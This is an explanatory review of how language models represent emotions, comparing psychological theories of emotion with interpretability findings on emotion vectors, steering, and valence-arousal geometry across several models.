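# How neural networks represent human emotions and mental states

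## What are the theories of emotion, and what could a network contain that matches them?

Artificial neural networks that learn from human language or images develop internal patterns that correspond to emotions such as fear and joy, and others that correspond to what a person believes or wants. Researchers find these patterns by recording the numbers a network computes as it processes a text or a picture, and they often compare how the patterns are arranged with psychologists' theories of human emotion. The five most relevant theories are basic-emotion theory, the circumplex model, appraisal theory, the theory of constructed emotion and semantic space theory. They differ on what an emotion is and how many there are, so they lead to different expectations about what a network contains.

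A user might write to an AI assistant, "The clinic rang. My scan wasn't clear and they want more tests on Thursday. My husband says it's nothing, but I can't stop thinking about it. What should I ask them?" Most readers would call the writer afraid, or at least anxious. Theories of emotion differ over what a word like "afraid" refers to.

### Five accounts of one worried message

According to basic-emotion theory, the writer is in a state of fear, one of a few separate states that evolved. Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, discussed a very similar case, in which a doctor says more tests are needed to confirm a terminal illness. Fear plausibly evolved for dangers that an animal could run from, and running doesn't help someone who needs a scan. Ekman thought the body might still prepare for flight, but left the question to future research.

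In Ekman's paper, "basic" means both that the emotions differ from one another in important ways and that they evolved to deal with "fundamental life-tasks" such as facing danger or losing someone. Ekman proposed nine characteristics that anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise share. Three distinguish one emotion from another: a universal signal (above all a facial expression), a distinctive physiology, and a typical kind of triggering event. The rest, such as quick onset and brief duration, help distinguish emotions from moods and other states. Ekman also treated each emotion as a family with a theme and variations. He and a colleague described more than 60 expressions of anger, all with lowered brows, a raised upper eyelid and tightened lips. Worry and panic could both belong to the fear family, but Ekman did not accept that the boundaries between families are fuzzy.

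The best evidence comes from faces. People in literate and preliterate cultures largely agreed on which expressions go with anger, fear, enjoyment, sadness and disgust, but people in only one of two preliterate cultures distinguished surprised faces from fearful ones. Ekman's group also reported distinct patterns of involuntary bodily activity for anger, fear and disgust, but not for enjoyment or surprise. The group found the same patterns again among the Minangkabau of Western Sumatra. Another researcher reported that the bodily pattern depended on how the experimenter induced the emotion. Ekman attributed that result to late measurement and weak emotions, but conceded that the matter was "far from settled".

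The circumplex model describes the writer's feeling as a position on two axes instead of a category. The axes are valence, or how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal, or how activated it is. The writer's worry is unpleasant and high in arousal. *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) placed eight concepts around a circle in steps of 45 degrees, with pleasure at 0°, arousal at 90°, displeasure at 180° and sleepiness at 270°. A word at angle θ then has valence cos θ and arousal sin θ. "Happy" was at 7.8°, so its coordinates are about (0.99, 0.14). "Tense", at 92.8°, is nearly pure arousal, with coordinates of about (−0.05, 1.00).

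Russell tested the circle with 28 emotion words. In one study, 36 students sorted the words into the eight categories and then arranged the categories in a ring. Ten produced exactly the predicted order. Another 34 students, none of whom had taken a psychology course, grouped the words by similarity without being told about a circle. A scaling procedure turned their groupings into a map. Two dimensions fitted the groupings far better than one, and a third added little. Russell made another map from ratings of the words on pleasure and arousal. Each of the three arrangements of the words accounted for 94 or 95% of the variance in another.

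These tasks test what people know about emotion words. To study feelings themselves, Russell asked 343 students how well a long list of adjectives described their own day. The first two principal components (the axes that in turn capture the most variation) accounted for 45.8% of the variance in the 28 words, and the next three together for only 13.1%. The circle reappeared, but more than half of the variation lay outside these two components, partly because answers to single adjectives are unreliable. Barrett and Russell (1999), in *The Structure of Current Affect*, concluded that describing affect requires two dimensions, since the same two had appeared in self-reports, in the meanings of words across many cultures and in ratings of faces.

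The circumplex places "afraid" and "angry" close together, so an assistant that had only its two coordinates would have trouble telling a frightened patient from a furious one. Russell thought any further dimensions, such as dominance, describe an emotion's causes or consequences, not the emotion itself.

Appraisal theory explains emotions by those causes. The psychologist Klaus Scherer holds that an emotion results from a series of checks that a person runs on an event, often without deliberate thought. Scherer (1997), in *Profiles of Emotion-antecedent Appraisal*, lists these checks as novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, whether the event helps or hinders a goal, the ability to cope, and compatibility with standards. The clinic's call came suddenly, it threatens something the writer cares about, and the writer can do little before Thursday, which suggests fear. If the clinic had lost the first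 scan, the same delay would be someone's fault and would violate a standard, so the theory would predict anger.

Scherer tested his predictions with 2,921 people in 37 countries, who recalled occasions when they felt joy, sadness, fear, anger, disgust, shame and guilt and answered questions about how they had judged each event. Their answers supported many of the predictions but not all. Each emotion had a similar appraisal profile across regions of the world, though some regions differed consistently. The test was rough because it used only eight questions for a theory that by then had sixteen finer checks, and because the respondents were describing remembered events.

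Scherer reviews earlier attempts to identify emotions from appraisals alone. One used six appraisal factors and correctly classified 42% of cases among 15 emotions, where guessing would give about 7%. Human judges who read a full description of an event, which contained much more information than the abstract appraisals, reached only 65 to 70%. Valence is also important in appraisal theory. In *Driving the Emotion Process*, Scherer and Fontaine later found that one large valence factor dominated the appraisals. After removing its influence, they found six more factors, including coping ability, norm violation and whether oneself or another caused the event.

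In the theory of constructed emotion, which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett set out in 2017, an emotion begins with a bodily feeling. The writer has an unpleasant, agitated feeling, which constructionists call core affect and describe with the same two axes as the circumplex. The feeling becomes fear when the writer's brain interprets it using learned concepts. *Using the Theory of Constructed Emotion* describes emotions, in Barrett's phrase, as "the brain's best guess" from bodily sensation, past experience and social context. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* explains that the concepts come from a person's own history and from other people. On the morning of a wedding, the brain could interpret the same racing heart as excitement.

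Instances of fear can therefore differ widely in the face, the body and the brain. The word "fear" is still not arbitrary on this view, because its instances share something more abstract than any physical sign. The main evidence is that decades of brain imaging, facial coding and physiological measurement have not produced an agreed fingerprint for any one emotion, though some reviews of the imaging work disagree. Failing to find one is weaker evidence than a positive finding would be, because imprecise instruments could miss a fingerprint that exists. Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* that their theory and its rival rest on incommensurate assumptions and need different methods of evaluation. If so, no single experiment on people or networks will settle the argument.

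Semantic space theory, the most recent of the five, would place the writer somewhere between anxiety and fear, perhaps with some sadness. It comes from a study of reactions to 2,185 short videos. According to *Comparing Supervised and Unsupervised Approaches to Emotion Categorization in the Human Brain*, which reuses the data, 853 people took part. Some marked which of 34 emotions a clip evoked, while others rated clips on 14 scales such as valence and arousal. In *Self-report Captures 27 Distinct Categories of Emotion Bridged by Continuous Gradients*, Cowen and Keltner (2017) found that the videos reliably elicited 27 varieties of reported experience. These categories blended into one another along gradients, including one from anxiety through fear and horror to disgust and another from calmness to awe.

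*Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* (Cowen and Keltner, 2018), a reply to critics, separated three questions that the older debate had treated as one: how many kinds of emotion there are, whether they form clusters or gradients, and whether categories or general scales describe them better. On the third question, the 34 categories captured most of the information in the 14 scales, but the scales left much of the information in the categories unexplained.

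The number 27 depends partly on method. Cowen and Keltner took their 34 categories from existing theories and searched the web for videos to match. They then used a form of canonical correlation analysis to count the patterns of judgement that people reliably shared. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* cites this work as an example of how different methods lead to very different numbers of dimensions, and reports an objection from Barrett and colleagues that the technique favours the categories an investigator started with. Cowen and Keltner reply that the technique discovers dimensions rather than confirming a list. That answers the complaint about the statistics, but the analysis cannot undo the earlier choice of videos and labels.

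### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Emotions are only some of the mental states in the message. A belief is how someone takes the world to be, a desire is how they would like it to be, and an intention is what they have decided to do. The writer believes that the scan was unclear, wants to know what to ask, and apparently intends to go on Thursday. The husband believes, or at least says, that nothing is wrong. A reader has to keep his belief separate from hers without knowing who is right. Psychologists call the ability to attribute such states to others "theory of mind".

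Emotions and beliefs also depend on each other. If the writer learned that this clinic often repeats scans because patients move, the fear might fade, even though the scan would be the same. Appraisal theory includes this dependence. The circumplex can represent the change in feeling but not the reason for it.

### What a network contains

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer recomputes every token's list using the other tokens available to it. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation. By the middle of the stack, the activation at the word "nothing" in the sample message can carry information about the clinic and the husband as well as the word itself.

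An activation with several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction in that space is an arrow of length one. To measure how far an activation lies along a direction, researchers multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and add the results to get a score. With two dimensions, the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, while the activation (−1, 0.5) gives −0.2. If the score rises whenever fear is relevant, the arrow is an emotion direction for fear. Researchers usually find such a direction by comparing activations for texts that do and do not involve the emotion. The cosine of the angle between two directions is near 1 when they nearly coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Researchers can use these cosines to check whether a network's emotions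 form anything like Russell's circle.

A network learns these directions during training, without anyone writing them in by hand. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of human text, including fiction, news and forum arguments. A frightened character and an angry one tend to do different things next, so keeping track of characters' emotions helps the model predict the text. In post-training, developers use example conversations and feedback on the model's answers to turn it into an assistant. Models that process images learn from pictures, often with captions, so they learn from what people show as well as what they write.

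### What each theory would lead one to look for

| Theory | What to look for in the activations | What would fit badly |
|---|---|---|
| Basic emotions | A few separate clusters, one for each family, with gaps between them | Texts that shade evenly from one family into the next |
| Circumplex | Two dominant axes, valence and arousal, with the emotions in a ring around them | Large and stable differences between emotions that share both values, such as fear and anger |
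| Appraisal | Dependence on the situation: changing who is to blame, or whether the person can cope, changes the emotion | A fear direction that follows frightening words whatever the circumstances |
| Constructed emotion | High variation within a category, so that fear of a scan and fear of a dog look quite different | The same detailed pattern in every instance of fear |
| Semantic space | Some two dozen or more separable directions, with intermediate cases between neighbours | Two axes that reproduce nearly all the differences, or clusters with nothing between them |

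These expectations overlap more than the table suggests. A space with thousands of dimensions can contain both two dominant axes and dozens of finer distinctions. Finding valence as the largest axis would fit the circumplex, but Scherer and Fontaine also found a dominant valence factor among appraisals, and Cowen and Keltner's gradients follow smooth changes in valence too. The structure that remains after accounting for valence and arousal would distinguish the theories better. Constructed emotion is the hardest of the five to test this way. One direction shared by every instance of fear looks like a fingerprint, but a constructionist could interpret it as the learned concept that holds varied instances together.

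A more basic difficulty is that the theories are about people, while a network learns from what people write and show. Ekman warned that there is no reason to expect the vocabulary of emotion to map perfectly onto spontaneous emotional behaviour, and that people who describe their feelings coldly may idealise them or fall back on stereotypes. Russell distinguished the layman's mental map of emotion from reported feeling, but expected people to use that map when they report how they feel. Much of the evidence for the circumplex, appraisal theory and semantic space theory consists of such reports and of judgements about words.

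A language model trained on the writing of people who share that map could therefore reproduce Russell's circle without having a body or feelings. The match would be good evidence about how people describe emotions, but it would not confirm that the circumplex correctly describes what happens in a frightened person. For the same reason, a network without the circle would not refute the circumplex.

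## How do researchers find an emotion direction, and what can mislead them?

Researchers usually find an emotion direction by comparing a network's activations for texts that differ in emotion. The method grew out of work on sentiment, the difference between positive and negative text. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next token in reviews, and one of its neurons came to track sentiment. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) cites that neuron as an early example of structure that nobody had built in. In 2023 Tigges and colleagues found that language models represent sentiment along a direction, that negation shifts a text's position along it, and that altering activations along it changes what the models write.

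The most detailed study of separate emotions is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers computed vectors for 171 emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### From stories to vectors

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice. For each pairing of emotion and topic, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories of about a paragraph each, for a total of 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 overall. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and thoughts. Without the ban, a direction for fear might only detect the word "afraid". Every emotion also had the same 100 topics, so the averages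 for "desperate" and "calm" can't differ just because one emotion had more stories about evictions.

The team then recorded the model's activations for the stories at each layer. Within a story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, since the emotion may not be apparent before then. If a(s) is the average for story s, the average for emotion e is

u(e) = (1/1200) Σ a(s), summed over the stories for e.

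This vector contains much besides the emotion, including whatever all short stories have in common. To remove the common part, the researchers subtracted m, the mean of the 171 averages:

c(e) = u(e) − m.

The next step removes variation that has nothing to do with emotion. A model wrote unemotional dialogues about matters such as programming and geography, and the researchers calculated the principal components of the activations for these dialogues. They kept the first K components, p₁ to p_K, which together explained 50% of the variance, and removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along them:

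v(e) = c(e) − Σ (c(e) · pₖ) pₖ, summed over k = 1 to K.

The dot stands for the multiply-and-add operation that gives a score along a direction. Sofroniew and colleagues found that this step reduced fluctuations from token to token, but their main findings held without it. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The vectors are therefore differences between averages. The team used a different family of methods, sparse autoencoders (described below), only in early exploration, although some secondary reports say the vectors came from them.

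### A worked example

Suppose each activation in a network consists of only three numbers, and a researcher studies three emotions. The mean of the three averages in the table is (−1, −1, 4). Suppose also that neutral texts vary mainly along the third axis, which might reflect how much dialogue a text contains. The researcher treats this axis as a confound and drops it.

| Emotion | Average activation | After subtracting the mean | After dropping the third axis |
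|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid | (−2, 2, 6) | (−1, 3, 2) | (−1, 3) |
| Calm | (2, −2, 3) | (3, −1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Sad | (−3, −3, 3) | (−2, −2, −1) | (−2, −2) |

A new text produces the activation (−1, 2, 7). The researcher scales each emotion vector to length one and scores the text along it. The text scores 2.21 for afraid, −1.58 for calm and −0.71 for sad, so fear is the best match. The 7 has no effect because the researcher removed the third axis. If the researcher had kept it, an unemotional text full of dialogue, with the activation (0, 0, 7), would have scored 3.74 for afraid.

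Dropping an axis can also discard useful information. The frightened stories averaged 6 on the third axis and the others averaged 3, and dropping the axis removes that difference. This does no harm if the axis registered only dialogue, but if it also registered suspense, the researcher has lost information about part of what makes a story frightening.

The cosines between the finished vectors are −0.60 for afraid and calm, and −0.45 for sad with either of the others. Subtracting the mean, which statisticians call centring, made sad appear opposed to the other two, so these cosines don't show that the network represents all three emotions as opposites. If the researcher drops the third axis without centring, sad is at right angles to both of the others, with a cosine of 0.

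Some opposition is unavoidable after centring, because the centred vectors add up to zero. If n vectors of equal length sum to zero, the squared length of their sum is also zero. Divided by the squared length of one vector, it equals n plus the cosines for all n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The cosines therefore add up to −n and average −1/(n − 1). For three emotions the average is −0.5, very close to the average in the example, where the lengths differ slightly. For six emotions it is −0.2, so centring would produce mild opposition among Ekman's six even in a network that had none.

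For 171 emotions the average cosine is only −0.006, so centring cannot explain the clearly negative cosines that Sofroniew and colleagues found between emotions such as joy and sadness. But centring does make every vector depend on which emotions are in the list. More than half of the 171 words name unpleasant emotions, and a list with more pleasant ones would change the mean and therefore every vector.

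### Checking that the vectors respond to meaning

Stories written by a model contain that model's clichés. In the published samples, characters wipe sweaty palms on their jeans in two of the five "nervous" stories and in one "guilty" story. A vector for nervousness could therefore partly represent details like palms and jeans, and Sofroniew and colleagues accept that some confounds of this kind probably remain.

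They tested the vectors on other text. In a large collection of documents and conversations, the highest-scoring passages for each vector illustrated the matching emotion. They also wrote 12 prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, intended to suggest "desperate", the user has been unemployed for 18 months, has no savings left and just received an eviction notice. At the last token before the model's reply, the activations generally aligned with the vector for the intended emotion. All 12 prompts also activated the "loving" vector, which the researchers link to the assistant's tendency to answer with empathy. A score at that position can therefore reflect the coming reply as well as the user's situation.

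A more demanding test changed a single digit in a user's message. The user writes that they feel great, that they have taken 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a painkiller (8,000 mg in the other version), and that they would like help getting more. The larger dose is life-threatening. The researchers saw no clear difference between the two versions in the early layers, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose. A detector of frightening words could not produce this result, because the wording is cheerful and otherwise identical. The user expresses no fear, so the vector was responding to the danger itself.

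### Other ways to find a direction

Training a linear probe also starts from labelled activations, but an algorithm such as logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the label. Those weights can reflect any pattern that improves prediction, including accidental ones in the dataset. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character in a dialogue had, even when the character hid the emotion or discussed something else. On dialogues held back from training, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% across five kinds of scenario, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Yet when the researchers applied it to ordinary documents, the top-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They suspect that the probe had overfitted to quirks of its training dialogues. The held-back dialogues came from the same source and had the same quirks, so testing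 on them could not expose the problem.

Zou and colleagues used contrast prompts, which typically present a text, tell the model to consider how much of a concept the text contains, and stop just before the answer. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, computed the differences between activations for pairs of texts, and took the first principal component of those differences as the concept's direction. Between 5 and 128 unlabeled texts are usually enough. They found directions for Ekman's six emotions in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, using more than 1,200 short scenarios that GPT-4 wrote without words that would give away the emotion.

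The first principal component captures whatever differs most between the paired texts, which is the emotion only if the texts are otherwise alike. The prompt also mentions the emotion, so a clear direction shows that the model can assess an emotion when asked, but not whether it does so in ordinary conversation.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for emotion directions without starting from a list of emotions. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers then search the set for directions that respond to emotional text, as Wu and colleagues did in work that Sofroniew and colleagues review. This can reveal distinctions nobody thought to look for. But people have to label the directions afterwards, and the autoencoder may split one emotion across several directions or miss it.

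The simplest approach is to look for a single neuron, which is one number in the activation, like the 2017 sentiment neuron. A neuron is easy to monitor and change, but many emotions may not have one of their own. In the worked example, the first number averages −3 for sad and −2 for afraid, and the second averages −3 for sad and −2 for calm, so neither number identifies sadness well on its own. Their sum does, because it averages −6 for sad and 0 for both afraid and calm.

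### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Each of these methods can show that it is possible to decode an emotion from the activations, but none shows that the network uses that information. A network might carry traces of a frightening word through many layers, and a probe could detect them even if they had no effect on the output.

Zou and colleagues therefore distinguish four kinds of experiment. Correlation shows that a direction goes along with an emotion. Manipulation, which includes steering, shows whether changing the direction changes the output. Termination removes the direction to find out whether the model needs it, and recovery puts it back after a complete removal to find out whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. If h is an activation and d is a direction of length one, the two most common interventions are

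steering: h′ = h + αd, where α sets the strength, and

ablation: h′ = h − (h · d)d, which reduces the score along d to zero.

Correlation alone doesn't show at which layers an emotion vector strongly influences a model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities and measured how active the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors were on the description of each activity. The correlation between these scores and the model's choices was about the same at every layer they tested, but steering with the vectors changed the choices strongly only in the middle layers.

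Interventions can mislead as well, because emotion directions overlap. Ablating the afraid direction from the activation (−1, 2, 7) in the worked example leaves (−0.3, −0.1, 7). The afraid score falls to 0, but the sad score rises from −0.71 to 0.28 and the calm score from −1.58 to −0.25. If the network then behaved differently, the cause could be less fear, more sadness or more calm. A researcher can only separate these explanations by also steering with the neighbouring emotions.

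Steering a model too strongly can also mislead researchers. Sofroniew and colleagues express steering strength as a fraction of the average length of an activation. With the "blissful" vector at 0.3, the model described defrauding elderly people as delightful, so it was still responding to the topic. At 0.5, it wrote about spreading happiness and did not mention the fraud. A change in behaviour at that strength may only mean that the model can no longer process the question properly.

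### How much the procedure matters

Two studies can follow the same general method and still get different vectors. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, tested this on two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One procedure took activations while the model read short passages about an emotion, and the other took them from text the model generated itself. To compare the procedures, Jeong listed the cosines between all pairs of emotion vectors under each and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. A value of 1 means the pairs have the same order of similarity under both procedures, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

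| What differs between the two procedures | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or generating, both at 16-bit precision | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Eight settings within generation | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit precision, both generating | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Reading at 16-bit or generating at 8-bit | 0.409 | 0.325 |

The eight settings are details a paper might leave to an appendix: the number of prompts and of samples, how randomly the model picks words, the text length, the token position, the layer, the chat formatting and the baseline the researcher subtracts. Changing them all together left almost no agreement. Precision is the number of bits that store each number in the model, and people often use 8 bits to save memory.

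These figures are more a warning than a measurement of separate effects. They come from only two models, and Jeong defines one of the set-ups in the second row differently in the text and in a figure caption. The first row mixes several changes, because the reading procedure also used a different token position, layer and baseline. In Mistral, the reading vectors agreed better with 8-bit generation than with 16-bit generation, the opposite of what one would expect if lower precision only added noise.

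Other results suggest that vectors are more stable when researchers change less. Jeong used the same reading procedure throughout and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between the instruction-trained versions of five models. Sofroniew and colleagues derived a second set of vectors from dialogues instead of stories. On the same test texts, the scores from one set explained an average of 66% of the variance in the scores from the other.

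The choice of stories still affects the results. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the Anthropic procedure on two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with nine stories per emotion. They reconstructed the steps from the published description because Anthropic had released no code. Each model processed one set of stories written by Apertus and another written by Gemma. With the Apertus stories, the correlation between the second principal component and human ratings of arousal peaked at 0.17 in Apertus and 0.21 in Gemma. With the Gemma stories, it peaked at 0.45 and 0.41. A researcher who used only the Apertus stories might have concluded that these models barely represent arousal.

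Some models' activations are also unsuitable for cosine comparisons. Jeong measured the average cosine between activations for 20 unrelated neutral sentences, a quantity called anisotropy. It was 0.49 in the instruction-trained version of Mistral but 0.997 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B, where the activations for almost every sentence point the same way, leaving little room for differences between emotions. The base Gemma model's emotion geometry correlated at only about 0.2 with that of every other model, including its own instruction-trained version. Rescaling the cosines cannot help because it leaves their rank order unchanged. Jeong recommends reporting the anisotropy with each comparison and treating results as unreliable when it exceeds about 0.95.

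## Do language models arrange emotions by pleasantness and intensity?

Most of the language models that researchers have examined arrange emotions by pleasantness, but fewer clearly arrange them by intensity. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues calculated the principal components of their 171 emotion vectors. The first component runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism and accounts for 26% of the variance. The second separates serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones and accounts for 15%. Across the 45 emotions that also appear in an older set of human ratings, the first component correlated with rated pleasure (r = 0.81) and the second with rated arousal (r = 0.66).

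These are large shares. After centring, the 171 vectors can vary in 170 independent directions, and if they varied equally in all of them, each component would account for about 0.6% of the variance. But the two axes together account for only 41%, so a map of valence and arousal alone would discard the other 59%. Some of that is probably noise from the stories, and some may separate specific emotions such as fear and anger. The second axis is also an imperfect measure of arousal, since a correlation of 0.66 means they share about 44% of their variance.

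Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on the base version of Google's open model Gemma 2 27B, which has had no post-training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new set of 205,200 stories, and Gemma processed them. Gemma's first three components accounted for 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. The third component fits poorly with a two-dimensional theory because it is nearly as large as the second, whereas in Russell's data on students' own feelings, the components after the second were much smaller. The third might correspond to dominance, the feeling of being in control, but Hollowell has not tested that.

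Claude wrote the stories for both studies, so the geometry could partly reflect Claude's style of fiction. To test this, Hollowell checked which of Gemma's emotion vectors rise and fall together on other documents and conversations. The pattern closely matched the similarities between the vectors (r = 0.907), but the check used only the 723 documents that activated the vectors most.

### Valence appears in most models

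In Gemma 2 27B, the first component correlated with rated pleasure at 0.72. Because only 45 emotions were compared, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.54 to 0.85, so the result is compatible with Claude's 0.81. The correlation was steady from layer 27 to layer 43 of the model's 46 layers. Since this is a base model, the axis must come from pretraining. Jeong found that post-training changes the arrangement of emotions very little, with correlations of 0.92 or more between the base and instruction-trained versions of the same model in five model families.

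Researchers can find a valence axis with very little text. Radwan, Liu and colleagues wrote one short story for each of nine emotions and had a language model paraphrase each story 50 times (*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, 2026). They averaged the activations for each emotion and took the first principal component of the nine averages. They then used this direction in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to score sentences from film reviews. A randomly chosen positive sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one 83% of the time, about the same rate as for a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled examples.

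Radwan and colleagues repeated this in 14 models and did not detect the axis in three older, small ones. The axes correlated at 0.995 between sizes of Qwen3 but at only 0.585 between model families, so Radwan and colleagues' description of the axis as essentially the same across models fits the Qwen3 family much better than the whole set.

The axis can also appear at different depths. van der Ben and colleagues found peak correlations with human valence ratings of 0.72 to 0.83 in their two open models, depending on the model and the stories. In Apertus-8B, the correlation was near zero through the first half of the network and passed 0.6 at layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked at layer 13 or 16 of 42. With one set of stories, it then fell almost to zero by layer 18, even though the overall arrangement of the emotions hardly changed. Valence was no longer the largest source of variation,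 but the model had probably kept the information. A researcher who looked only at layer 18 could have concluded that the model had no valence axis.

### Why arousal is harder to pin down

Arousal correlates less strongly than valence in every study that measured both. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (Ries, Deas and McKeown, 2026) found this difference in three models and four languages.

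In Gemma 2 27B, the second component correlated with rated arousal at 0.67, almost the same as in Claude. But Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because an axis also had to persist when the number of emotions and the layer changed. When Hollowell recalculated the components for random sets of 27 emotions, arousal was no longer on the second component in two out of three sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. Changing the layer had an even larger effect. Under a fixed rule for which end of the axis counts as aroused, the correlation was 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and it was reliably positive only from layer 27 onward.

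Part of the explanation is mathematical. When two principal components capture nearly the same amount of variance, a small change in the data can rotate them. Suppose two axes have variances a and b, and a change in the list of emotions introduces a covariance c between them. The components then turn by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2c / (a − b).

If c is 0.9, in the same units as Gemma's variance shares, the first two components (26.7 and 13.4) rotate by about 4°, while the second and third (13.4 and 11.6) rotate by 22.5°. The same disturbance therefore barely moves valence but mixes arousal with whatever the third component contains.

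Hollowell's results fit this account. At layer 26, information about arousal was spread over the second and third components. The second alone had an absolute correlation of 0.41 with arousal, while the best combination of the two reached 0.71. Sofroniew and colleagues describe a similar mixture in Claude that varies by layer.

If arousal is spread over several components, a researcher can look for the combination that predicts it best. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this with GoEmotions, Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations at the last token of each comment and subtracted the average for neutral comments. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best single component correlated with valence at 0.89 but with arousal at only 0.54. They then used ridge regression, which finds the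 weighted combination of components that best predicts ratings while keeping the weights small. The resulting axes correlated with valence at 0.97 and with arousal at 0.87.

| Study | Model | Emotions | Choice of axes | Valence (r) | Arousal (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | First two components | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B (base) | 171 | First two components | 0.72 | 0.67 |
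| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 171 | First two components, best layer and stories | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 171 | First two components, best layer and stories | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | Best single component | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | Fitted combination | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The last row isn't comparable with the others, because a regression with several adjustable weights can come close to many different sets of 27 ratings, whereas nobody adjusted Claude's first two components to match any ratings. In their main analysis, Sun and colleagues also had the model itself rate each emotion word for valence and arousal. When they used human ratings instead, the correlation for arousal rose to 0.95, so the result doesn't depend on using the model's own ratings. The two arousal axes agreed only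 moderately, though, with cosines above 0.65, compared with more than 0.90 for the two valence axes.

In a harder test, Sun and colleagues applied the fitted axes to material that was not used in the fit. They projected 44,728 English words onto the axes and compared the results with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, or about 50% and 5% of the variance. They suggest that valence is largely a property of the word itself, while arousal depends on the situation, which a single word does not specify. For example, "party" is pleasant in most contexts, but it could refer to a quiet lunch or a night of dancing. Arousal's dependence on the situation would also help explain why van der Ben and colleagues found much stronger arousal axes with one set of stories than with another.

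### A circle, a disc or a V

Emotions mapped on two main axes could form a ring or fill the middle of the map. To test for a ring, Sun and colleagues placed the 27 emotions on their fitted axes, found the best-fitting circle, and divided the emotions' average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. This score would be infinite for a perfect ring and 2√2, or about 2.83, for points spread evenly over a filled disc. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.08, Qwen3-8B 3.13 and Qwen3-14B 2.76. Llama's emotions therefore leave the centre fairly empty, but Qwen3-14B's score is no evidence of a ring.

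Sun and colleagues also caution that their method favours a ring among the vectors if the model's ratings of the 27 words form one, because the regression selects directions that agree with those ratings. The method does not guarantee a ring, since the vectors come from whole comments rather than from the words.

Another problem is that the list contains few low-arousal emotions. Llama rated 24 of the 27 words as activated, relief as neutral, and only sadness and disappointment as deactivated. GoEmotions has no label for calm, relaxed or sleepy, which occupy much of the lower half of Russell's circle. Because the method first subtracts the average rating, "low arousal" on the fitted map means below the average for a list of mostly activated emotions.

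Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used the same collection of comments and found that emotions form a V, with pleasant and unpleasant emotions on two arms that meet at neutral. Some psychologists prefer this shape to a circle because very pleasant and very unpleasant feelings both tend to be intense. Choi and Weber asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in each comment and kept the activations for the comments that the model labelled correctly. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart and used its accuracy as the distance between them on a map. The maps matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance at 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. The much larger LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct also produced a V.

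The two studies treat neutral comments differently, which may account for much of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues subtracted the neutral average from every vector, so neutral does not appear on their map. Choi and Weber kept it as a point. The data contain no calm emotions, so neutral is naturally the lowest point, and the other emotions rise from it on both sides. The shape on the map therefore depends partly on which labels the researchers included.

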